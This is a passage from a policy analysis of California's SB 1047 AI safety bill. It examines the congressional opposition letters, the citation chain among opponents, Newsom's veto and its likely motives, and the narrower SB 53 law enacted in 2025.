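On open models, Lofgren cited a July report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the president. The agency recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them "at this time". This was some of her best evidence, because it came from the Biden administration, which took the risks of AI seriously. But the recommendation was limited to the present, and SB 1047 would have applied only to models larger than any then available.

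Lofgren was less convincing on the shutdown requirement. She said no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". But many startups already built products on closed models such as OpenAI's, which the developer runs on its own servers and can withdraw.

She supported CalCompute and the protections for whistleblowers, but asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

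Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), saying he had first learned of her concerns when his staff received the letter. He found her remark about speed "somewhat puzzling" because he had outlined the bill the previous year and the Senate had passed it more than two months before she wrote.

Wiener answered the charge that he was ignoring present harms by saying that the California legislature usually deals with one problem per bill. It had started the session with more than 50 bills on AI, and about 30 were still pending. He listed nine that he supported, on subjects such as deepfakes, election misinformation and automated decisions, and said that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the others. This was a good answer to Lofgren and Li, who had both made this complaint, because the legislature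 could address both present and future harms.

### The eight House Democrats and Nancy Pelosi

Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley Democrat, said in a statement on August 13 that he wanted AI legislation and appreciated the bill's intention, but feared that "the bill as currently written would be ineffective" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Two days later, he and Lofgren asked Newsom to veto the bill, along with fellow California Democrats Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa.

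The eight members of Congress acknowledged that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation, according to Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Their timing was also unusual, because they asked for the veto on August 15, before the Assembly had voted on the bill. A committee approved the largest set of amendments to the bill that same day, so their letter addressed a version that Wiener was already replacing.

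Much of the letter came from Lofgren. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes the eight as warning of "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions". Lofgren had used the same sentence on August 7. The passages Roll Call quotes, on the infancy of the science and on hypothetical risks, also closely follow hers. The eight signatures showed how much political support her view had, but they were not eight separate assessments of the bill.

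Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, announced her opposition on August 16. In her statement, reproduced on Longterm Wiki as *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, she wrote that many in Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She said Congress was still working out which standards to set, and pointed to a House task force led by two Californians, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte. She also said California should help "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big technology companies, dominate AI.

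Fortune suggested that Pelosi may have had a personal motive for opposing the bill, because Wiener was interested in her seat and might one day have run against her daughter Christine. The possible rivalry is weak evidence of her motive, since eight colleagues without that motive had opposed the bill the day before.

### The letter about the amended bill

Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on August 19, this time to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, with a copy to Newsom. Their letter is the most useful of the congressional documents because it deals with the amended bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) said the amendments had made "great improvements" and praised the new public reporting requirements. They again supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill.

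They no longer mentioned kill switches and relied more on arguments that the amendments had not affected. One was that the federal government could better prevent biological and chemical weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. This was reasonable, since instructions alone do not produce a weapon, but it did not apply to cyberattacks, which the bill also covered and which need little more than computers.

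They also worried that a law covering only a few large firms would help those firms influence their regulators. But applying the bill to more companies would have put its costs on the small firms they wanted to protect. They suggested that legislators find ways for small firms to comply with the same requirements, but didn't propose any.

Some of their evidence did not support their conclusion. They said a 2023 paper had debunked reports of "emergent abilities", which are skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. According to the paper, many of the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. A model that improves steadily can still become dangerous, so the paper was not a reason to think the risk was small.

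### Did the bill require compliance with guidance that did not exist?

The most disputed claim in the letters was about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Lofgren wrote on August 7 that the bill required companies to "adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and NIST, "which does not yet exist". According to Lovely, the eight House Democrats repeated the claim about NIST on August 15.

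Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, responded to the eight members and Pelosi the following week. Gandhi called the claim "incorrect on two counts", because the bill did not require companies to follow NIST's guidance and NIST had published some guidance in July.

Gandhi was right that guidance existed, but he left out that the most relevant document, on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, was a draft. Wiener had been more careful, telling Lofgren that NIST had "not yet issued final guidance" but had recently published a detailed draft. Lofgren would have been correct if she had said that NIST's work was unfinished.

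Gandhi was also right about the final bill, which required developers to consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from NIST and other bodies, but did not require them to comply with either. Lofgren's description fits the spring versions better, because those required developers to incorporate such guidance. She was also wrong that the bill based liability on the guidance. Courts would have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and NIST's guidance was not one of the four factors they would have had to consider.

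On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". This was much easier to defend than the earlier claim, which they did not repeat.

By then, the original claim had spread. On August 9, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) announced that it was joining the opposition and shortened Lofgren's sentence in a way that seemed to say NIST itself did not exist. Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* repeated the claim that companies would have to comply with guidelines that nobody had developed.

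### Were the risks hypothetical and the matter federal?

Encode Justice also disputed the claim that catastrophic harms were hypothetical. Gandhi wrote that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons" and that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a crude hacking tool. Wiener had made a more cautious claim to Lofgren, citing reporting that models were approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified such weapons as a potential threat from their models.

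Wiener's version was enough to justify testing. The members were right that no AI model had caused mass casualties, but the bill was about future models, and the safety record of smaller, existing models was limited evidence about those. The lack of a proven danger was a better argument against heavy penalties than against testing, since testing is how a developer would find out whether the danger was real.

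Gandhi pointed out that Congress could override a state law whenever it passed its own, so California's bill would not have stopped it from setting a national standard. He found it surprising that members of a deadlocked Congress were trying to block a state from acting, and noted that the country still had no comprehensive privacy law.

Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that they had often defended California's laws, including its privacy law, against federal interference, but that the national interest was stronger here. They argued that only the federal government could negotiate international agreements on AI, and that a mistake in California could endanger the country's lead over China. These were good reasons to prefer a federal law, but weaker reasons to prefer having no law until Congress acted, unless the bill would have done serious harm in the meantime.

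Gandhi's weakest argument was that the members were going against their constituents, because he relied on the one-sided May poll showing 77 percent support.

### Who cited whom

Within a few weeks, opponents were citing one another as authorities. Pelosi linked to Lofgren's letter, the letter from the eight members and Li's article, and advised "interested parties" to consult Li. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members of Congress in its own letter against the bill.

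| Date | Document | Opponents it cited |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Lofgren's letter to Wiener | None of the academics or companies campaigning against the bill |
| August 9 | CalChamber article | Li, Lofgren and the university researchers |
| August 16 | Pelosi's statement | Li, Lofgren and the eight House Democrats |
| August 21 | OpenAI's letter | Pelosi, Lofgren and other members of Congress |
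| August 22 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce letter | Lofgren and Khanna |
| Late August | Joint letter published by NetChoice and the R Street Institute | The eight House Democrats and academics |

Business groups kept citing these opponents until the end of August. On August 21, CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) quoted Lofgren and Pelosi alongside the university researchers. After the final vote, CCIA (2024), the computer industry association, cited Pelosi and the eight House Democrats, though it wrongly called Pelosi the House minority leader.

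Lovely described this process as laundering, in which a16z's misleading claims passed through "more reputable people" until others repeated them as fact. The citations support only part of that account. Pelosi relied on Li, and OpenAI relied on Pelosi, but Lofgren wrote to Wiener the day after Li's article appeared and did not mention the article.

After the veto, Lovely wrote in *With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy* that the congressional letter had prominently cited Li, but neither the August 7 letter nor the August 19 letter mentions her. Li and Lofgren had probably both picked up arguments that opponents had been making since the spring.

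The chain made the opposition look broader and better informed than it was. Pelosi presented Li as California's leading AI academic but did not mention Russell, who taught at Berkeley and had publicly backed the bill nine days earlier. A legislator who read only Pelosi's statement would not have known that prominent AI researchers disagreed about the bill, or that Li had a financial connection to a16z.

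### Industry influence on the members

Gandhi wrote that the members' arguments "clearly echo talking points" from companies that resist regulation. Government Technology also noted that the arguments resembled those of Meta and venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. Lovely said that a16z had encouraged senior politicians to "badmouth" the bill, but he did not name the politicians or give evidence of the contacts.

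Lofgren and Eshoo said on August 19 that they had consulted "extensively" with the Democratic staff of the Science Committee, most of whom were scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts. The staff had written Lofgren a memo on the amendments, which she and Eshoo attached. This makes it unlikely that the two had simply signed an industry letter. They also praised particular provisions and dropped claims after the amendments, which suggests that someone had read the new text.

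But a company's argument could easily have reached a letter through a member's staff. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their staff were in constant contact with companies of all sizes, open-source developers, venture capital firms, academics and civil society groups. The clearest sign of outside influence in the letters is the sentence that the eight members appear to have copied from Mozilla and its partners, who were campaigning for open-source software and had no stake in a16z's investments.

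The members also had their own reasons to protect the industry. Lofgren, Khanna and Eshoo represented San Jose, Santa Clara and Palo Alto, where many voters work for technology companies or depend on their success. Politicians from such districts often side with the main local employers without being lobbied. Donations from technology companies and their employees would also be weak evidence that anyone had bought the letters, because members from Silicon Valley can expect such donations whatever bills are under discussion.

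Lofgren also had direct access to Newsom. Roll Call published a photograph of the two sitting together at the Democratic National Convention, a few days after the eight members wrote to him, though it doesn't show that they discussed the bill.

Lofgren praised Newsom's veto of the bill. She said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that AI rules should be based on "empirical data" and that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance".

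Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, then asked Pelosi and other members who had opposed the bill to act on what they had said. In *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, MacKenzie writes that the group wanted them to pass federal protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. This was a fair test of their position because Lofgren and Eshoo had praised those protections in SB 1047, and a law that lets employees report dangers does not have to wait for better safety tests.

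## The governor's veto and what explains it

Newsom had until September 30, 2024, to sign or veto SB 1047. If he did neither, it would become law, as Lazzaro explained in *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge* (2024). Opponents therefore needed him to veto a bill that his fellow Democrats had passed by wide margins.

### Pressure from both sides

More than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill, and more than 7,000 signed a petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by the bill's supporters. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that more than 125 people in entertainment, including the actor Pedro Pascal and the producer Shonda Rhimes, wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, asking him to stand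 up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

Dean Ball, the critic of the bill who had worked on the joint poll, wrote that some of the actors dismissed the possibility of catastrophe and supported the bill because they disliked AI in general. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* quotes this comment.

The Chamber of Progress answered with an AI-generated rock song that included the line "veto the chains that hold us down". Opponents could also reach Newsom privately, since a16z and Y Combinator had both hired lobbyists close to him. KQED's *California Blinks* reports that industry insiders on both sides lobbied his office heavily during the month, as did members of Congress and celebrities.

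### Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce

Newsom first explained his thinking at length on September 17 at Dreamforce, a conference that the software company Salesforce holds in San Francisco. His interviewer was Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child. While on stage, Newsom signed several bills against deceptive AI-generated content and said he had 38 more AI bills to consider.

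TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) quotes Newsom's most specific objection, a concern about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He did not say which provision would cause this. The August amendments had already resolved the objection about shutdowns, though companies might still have become more cautious about publishing their largest models.

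Opponents had been making the same argument in similar words. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter that Yann LeCun signed, warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development and have a downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. The overlap shows that one of the campaign's main arguments had reached Newsom, though he may not have read the letter itself, since "chilling effect" is a stock phrase in politics.

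Newsom also said he had to weigh "demonstrable" risks against hypothetical ones and that he "can't solve for everything." Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical".

But he was less alarmed than a16z. According to TechCrunch, he suggested that people had probably overstated how much the bill would disrupt the industry overnight. He was more concerned that California would lose its lead after several years of signing "the wrong bills". He also said he felt a deep responsibility to address the more extreme fears about AI. TechCrunch cautioned that he may have been playing to an audience of technology workers.

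Newsom described his indecision to the Los Angeles Times in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Backstage at the conference, he had watched two AI leaders argue over whether he should sign, one saying "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not". He said SB 1047 was one of the rare bills where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were.

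Taken literally, the remark means that a single lobbyist or friend could have decided the matter. But Newsom did not say who had been calling, and he may only have meant that both sides had good arguments. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024), however, called the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year".

### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday, September 29, one day before the deadline. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each house, but the bill had passed the Assembly with six votes fewer than an override required.

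In his letter to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that California should act before a catastrophe. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them. The table compares his letter with the opponents' main arguments.

| Opponents' argument | Who made it | Newsom's position in the letter |
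|---|---|---|
| The law should regulate uses of AI, not models | Ng, BSA | Agreed; the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" |
| Computing power and cost are poor measures of danger | Y Combinator, CalChamber | Agreed; smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" |
| The bill would hold back innovation | a16z, Google, Meta | Shared the worry; the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement" |
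| The science of AI safety is immature | Lofgren, university researchers | Partly agreed; rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science" |
| Catastrophic risks are hypothetical | Chamber of Progress, Lofgren | Mostly disagreed; there was a problem to solve |
| Safety rules should be federal | OpenAI, CalChamber | Disagreed; a "California-only approach may well be warranted" |
| Developers could go to jail for perjury | Y Combinator, a16z | Not mentioned |
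| The shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI | Y Combinator, Li | Not mentioned |
| Startups would suffer | a16z, NVCA | Not mentioned |
| Companies would leave California | Y Combinator, NVCA | Not mentioned |
| China would take the lead | a16z | Not mentioned |
| The bill was unconstitutional | a16z, Chamber of Progress | Not mentioned |

Newsom left perjury and shutdown out of his veto message, probably because the August amendments had dealt with both. He also could hardly have complained that the bill would crush startups while objecting that it covered only the most expensive models.

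Newsom's silence on open source in the veto letter is harder to explain, because he had singled it out as a concern at Dreamforce 12 days earlier. He may have changed his mind, or his staff may have thought the argument would not stand up against the bill's final text.

Newsom was partly right when he wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. A covered model's developer would have had the same duties even if customers used the model only to answer routine emails. But the bill put no safety duties on those customers. As the blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the bill regulated whether a model was safe to release and did not restrict what anyone used it for afterward.

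Thezvi also argued that rules for particular uses would not prevent catastrophes, because someone can quickly adapt a capable general model to almost any purpose. For the harms SB 1047 addressed, this argument is stronger than Newsom's. His approach makes more sense for the other concerns he named, sensitive data and critical decisions, which the bill was not about.

Regulating uses of AI might also have burdened more companies. Ball warned against this approach after the veto, pointing out that businesses seeking contracts with California already had to document all their uses of generative AI. A law requiring the same of hospitals, banks and shops would have affected many small firms that SB 1047 did not cover.

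### Reactions to the veto

Pelosi praised Newsom on X less than an hour after the veto, according to White and Korte. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes a post in which she thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". Newsom had complained that the bill applied only to the largest systems, so signing it would have imposed no new duties on most of those small entrepreneurs.

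OpenAI also thanked Newsom and said it looked forward to working with the state on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy. The list left out catastrophic risk, although Newsom had just written that California had a role in regulating it. A popular "hacker house", a shared home for people in technology, threw an "SB 1047 Veto Party" (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*).

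Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of "massive corporations". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he complained that Newsom criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said it was "patently absurd" to imply that a bill shaped by leading AI researchers had no basis in evidence. The researchers' support was a reason to take the bill seriously, but it did not answer Newsom's point that methods for judging the risks were still changing.

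Gary Marcus, who had defended the bill against Li, told KQED that amendments had "watered down" the bill and that its value was mainly symbolic. In his view, the veto was a message to Silicon Valley that it could cause chaos without having to clean up.

Some supporters talked about working with unions and other critics of AI to seek a much broader law. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast associated with effective altruism, asked whether they should back a single bill covering catastrophic risks, jobs, actors' rights and disinformation. Ball urged them to try again with smaller bills instead, such as ones on audits or whistleblowers.

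### Did Newsom mean what he wrote?

Many supporters of the bill thought Newsom's complaint that it did not regulate small models was a pretext. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by thezvi, asked whether "one single person" in California believed it was his real reason. Astral Codex Ten said the constituency for a veto on those grounds was "zero".

CalChamber and Y Combinator both objected that the bill's thresholds were a poor guide to danger, but neither wanted the legislature to extend it to smaller models. They went slightly too far in using the gap between the thresholds and actual danger to argue against having any bill. A version covering more developers would have met even stronger opposition.

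One of Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources suggested a more charitable reading, that Newsom wanted to place responsibility on companies that deploy AI, whatever the size of the model. This fits most of the letter, and on this reading the remark about small models is an argument for a different kind of law. But *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a press release his office issued the same day, encouraged the harsher reading by saying the bill "falls short of" a comprehensive solution.

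Newsom's conduct before the veto is a reason to doubt that his objection about small models was decisive. Wiener said he would have welcomed that criticism while he could still change the bill, and he told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill went through the legislature. When Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that same weekend, he wrote that he had proposed several amendments, which the legislature had not accepted. Wiener is not a neutral witness, but Newsom's letter on SB 1047 mentions no such offer.

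Newsom's later conduct also suggests that he did not consider the danger of smaller models enough reason for a veto. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which has the same operations threshold as SB 1047 and therefore also leaves out smaller models. In January 2026 he called that law "a template for the nation", according to the San Francisco Public Press.

The rest of Newsom's explanation is more credible. Both at Dreamforce and in the letter, he expressed concern about California's lead in AI, and he disagreed with his allies in industry when he wrote that the state should regulate frontier AI. Thezvi credits only Ball with taking at least part of the letter at face value, because Ball believed, correctly, that Newsom intended to regulate AI further.

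### The state's economy and budget

Apart from the reasons given in his veto letter, the best-documented explanation is that Newsom wanted to protect an industry California depends on. He said at Dreamforce, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He began his letter by pointing out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

People who disagreed about the bill described Newsom as supportive of technology, so the description is probably right. Jim Wunderman, who leads the Bay Area Council, a business group that had asked for the veto, told White and Korte that Newsom had often tried to be "pro-tech". Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation and often criticizes the tech industry, told the Los Angeles Times that "his favorite word is 'innovation.'"

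Newsom's convictions also long predated the bill. He befriended technology executives as mayor of San Francisco, and in 2013 he published a book about using technology to reinvent government. In August 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the Assembly, the state began an AI partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia.

A more specific version of the same explanation is that Newsom was concerned about the state budget, since California's tax revenue rises and falls with the technology industry. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry that causes the largest swings in that revenue. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom knew a healthy technology sector helped pay for the state's social programs.

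These people spoke on the record, but they were inferring what Newsom thought. He did not mention the budget in his letter. The tax argument also assumes that SB 1047 would have noticeably reduced the industry's income, and Newsom seems to have doubted that the bill alone would do that.

### Donors and lobbyists

Critics of the veto mostly blamed money. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* argues that the governor vetoed the bill to avoid alienating powerful technology investors. Its main example is Ron Conway, an early investor in many startups and a major Democratic donor.

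When California voted in 2021 on whether to remove Newsom from office, Conway was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to keep him there. Capitol Weekly's *Top 100*, a ranking of influential people in state politics, describes Conway as someone Newsom "listens to on all things tech" in a profile written while SB 53 was pending.

The evidence that Conway used this influence against SB 1047 is weaker. White and Korte name him among the wealthy investors who fought the bill, but do not say he talked to Newsom about it. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, says he "apparently lobbied" against it. Transformer says he "reportedly" lobbied hard, without naming a witness.

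The case against the other two investors whom Astral Codex Ten names is mostly guesswork.

| Investor | Documented | Anonymous or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ron Conway | Donated to Newsom's 2021 campaign; opposed the bill; offered to help with a "safe AI regulatory framework" after the veto | That he lobbied against the bill himself, and that Newsom was repaying a favor |
| Reid Hoffman | Gave heavily to Democrats; praised Newsom's "leadership" after the veto | That he influenced the decision |
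| Garry Tan | Ran Y Combinator, which campaigned against the bill; thanked Newsom | That Newsom owed him a favor |

Hoffman praised the veto only after it was issued, so his praise doesn't show that he had asked for it. Tan had publicly opposed the bill since June and could plausibly have reached the governor through Y Combinator's lobbyist. But Astral Codex Ten says only that "something vaguely similar" to Conway's influence "probably applies" to Hoffman and Tan.

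Conway's financial motive is also unclear. Transformer reports that he owned stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which took different positions on the bill, and in Mistral, a French AI company that publishes open models. Astral Codex Ten says it does not fully understand why he opposed the bill, and adds that he seemed to have sincere views about innovation.

Newsom also had wealthy friends among the entertainers who asked him to sign SB 1047. Some of the entertainers were prominent Democrats, and disappointing them also carried a political risk. He had reduced that risk on September 17 by signing two other bills that gave performers more control over digital copies of their voices and likenesses, protections the actors' union had sought during its strike the previous year.

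Newsom's spokesperson, Bob Salladay, told White and Korte that the governor rejected the "friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry". No public evidence shows that Newsom exchanged the veto for donations. More likely, years of friendship and support made him more willing to believe investors' warnings, which would have given the investors influence even if nobody asked for a favor.

### Pelosi and the other Democrats

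Newsom would have found it harder to veto the bill if only companies and investors had opposed it. Because nine Democratic members of Congress also opposed it, he could reject it without seeming to side with business against his party. White and Korte describe Pelosi as close to Newsom and call the members' opposition another blow to Wiener.

The public part of this pressure is documented. Lofgren wrote to Newsom and, before a key vote, personally urged state legislators to reject the bill. It is not known whether Pelosi called Newsom, and the idea that he wanted political cover is an inference from the timing and their friendship.

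Newsom's letter offers mixed support for this explanation. His insistence on "empirical evidence" resembles Lofgren's complaint that the science was immature. But he rejected the members' argument that safety regulation belonged in Washington, and he did not mention that any member of Congress agreed with him. If he had wanted their support mainly as political cover, he had good reason to cite it.

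*Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, a filmmaker's account, makes the same claim as Lovely, that a16z's arguments reached Congress through Li. The letters only partly support this. Li also had her own access to Newsom. She interviewed him on stage earlier in 2024, and on the day of the veto he named her among the experts who would advise the state on AI safety.

### Presidential ambition

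Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that a politician who might run for president within four to eight years would be scared of angering "a lot of tech donors". Transformer and thezvi also suggested that Newsom was thinking about the presidency.

None of them had direct evidence. KQED noted at the time that Newsom's ambitions were "presumably on hold", because Kamala Harris, a fellow California Democrat, was the party's nominee. If Harris had won, he would probably have had to wait until 2032 to run for president. The polls also complicate the argument, since a future candidate could have seen some advantage in signing a bill that most voters liked once they had heard both sides.

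The explanation seems somewhat stronger in hindsight. Axios' *Newsom on AI "doomers," Trump and being called "slick"* (March 2026) described the governor as positioning himself for the 2028 election as a progressive who was "not hostile to business". It reported that many technology leaders had soured on California's politics but remained friendly with him. But his strategy in 2026 is weak evidence of his motive in 2024, because his party lost the presidency in between.

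Newsom may have been cautious rather than calculating. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the AI industry. With so many people in the industry calling it dangerous, he said, "maybe the safer step is just vetoing". Cutler similarly described Newsom as "actually quite risk-averse".

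### How much difference the campaign made

Newsom might have vetoed the bill even without the public campaign. He gave an equivocal answer when asked about the bill in May, according to KQED's *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct*. That was before a16z's podcast, Y Combinator's letter and the statements from members of Congress, although trade associations had been objecting since the spring.

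He had also sided with technology companies before. In 2023 he vetoed a bill from the Teamsters union that would have required a human operator in driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. He vetoed a similar bill the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Both times he went against a powerful union whose support Democrats usually want. Neither a16z's warnings about AI startups nor the dispute over open source was a factor in either veto.

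But opposition from trade groups was not enough to guarantee a veto from Newsom. In 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, although the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed it, and in 2022 he signed a children's online privacy law that NetChoice then challenged in court. Unlike those laws, SB 1047 affected an industry he thought California could lose, and its opponents included well-known academics and Democrats.

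The campaign recruited some of those allies and supplied arguments to others, so it probably made the veto easier. It may also have added to the uncertainty that Kousser described. A governor without technical expertise would have heard from a Stanford professor, a nonprofit such as Mozilla and hundreds of founders that the bill threatened open-source AI. Some of them repeated inaccurate claims, but their concern was often real. At the veto party, the documentary maker met many founders who were sincerely worried about open source.

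Opponents gave themselves much of the credit for the veto. In *A victory for innovation and open source*, Andrew Ng wrote that many people had been "instrumental in defeating the bill". He singled out a16z's Martin Casado for organizing "significant community efforts", along with LeCun and Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue. Activists on the winning side usually believe their work mattered, and Ng had less reason than most to consider that Newsom already leaned toward his view.

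SB 53, which reached Newsom in September 2025, was the closest thing to a test of why he had vetoed SB 1047 the year before. Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025) reports that the major AI laboratories had not publicly opposed SB 53 and that Anthropic supported it. Newsom signed it, but Wiener had also made this bill narrower, centering it on publishing safety protocols and reporting serious incidents. The signature therefore does not show whether the opposition to SB 1047 or the text of that bill had mattered more to Newsom.

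## What California enacted after the veto

On the day of the veto, Newsom named three experts to help the state write better rules for frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had attacked SB 1047 in an article; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist and dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The three led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on June 17.

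### What the advisory group recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) did not endorse or oppose any bill. Its coauthors included Joseph Gonzalez, one of the Berkeley professors who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

The group mostly recommended transparency. It wanted developers to disclose how they obtain data, how they keep their models safe and secure, how they test them before release and how they track their effects afterward. It also favored protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents to the government. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims.

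The group considered computing power the most useful cost-based measure available for setting thresholds, but advised combining it with other measures and revising it as the technology changed. Newsom had objected in his veto message that SB 1047 judged models by their size and cost. His advisers still supported using computing power, though more cautiously than the bill did.

The group offered much less on liability. Its eight principles included no new rule on who should pay when a model causes harm, although *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) had raised liability and insurance in April.

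### Wiener's second bill

Wiener had already introduced SB 53, at first a modest bill about whistleblowers and the CalCompute public computing cluster. On July 9, three weeks after the group's report, he added safety disclosure requirements for the largest AI companies. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the group's recommendations for the new provisions. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026.

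The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of the risks from using their models internally, as the law firm O'Melveny explains.

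SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. A company violates the law by ignoring its own plan, misleading the public about the plan, or failing to publish or report what the law requires. A company can therefore comply by adopting and following a weak plan, provided the plan covers the required topics.

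The table compares the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) with the last version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature printed.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power | More than 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes, backed by a duty of reasonable care | Yes, but the developer sets its own standard |
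| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and any models the developer controls | None required |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees whose work involves managing safety risks |
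| Liability for harm | Attorney general could seek damages | No new liability |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computing power, or 30 percent for repeat violations, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

SB 1047 would have fully covered a startup that raised $2 billion, earned almost nothing and spent $200 million on computing power for one model. Under SB 53, the same startup would have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety plan. It also wouldn't face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

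SB 53 also has no minimum training cost. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to train models above 10^26 operations and will then be covered by the law, which a16z had wrongly predicted would happen under SB 1047. The revenue test will exempt most of them from the heavier duties.

Legislators weakened the bill before it reached Newsom. In September, they removed a requirement for outside audits. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also reduced the number of people the whistleblower provisions protect. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

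### Where the 2024 opponents stood

SB 53 met several of the objections to SB 1047. It had no perjury clause, no shutdown requirement, no duties before training and no new liability for harm. It also left out phrases opponents had called vague, such as "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk". But it was still a state law and still regulated the developers of models rather than particular uses of AI.

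| Organization | Position on SB 1047 | Position on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed it |
| Meta | Raised concerns | Called it a step toward balanced regulation, with room for improvement |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | No public opposition |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal or European commitments to count as compliance |
| a16z | Opposed | Objected to state regulation of AI development |
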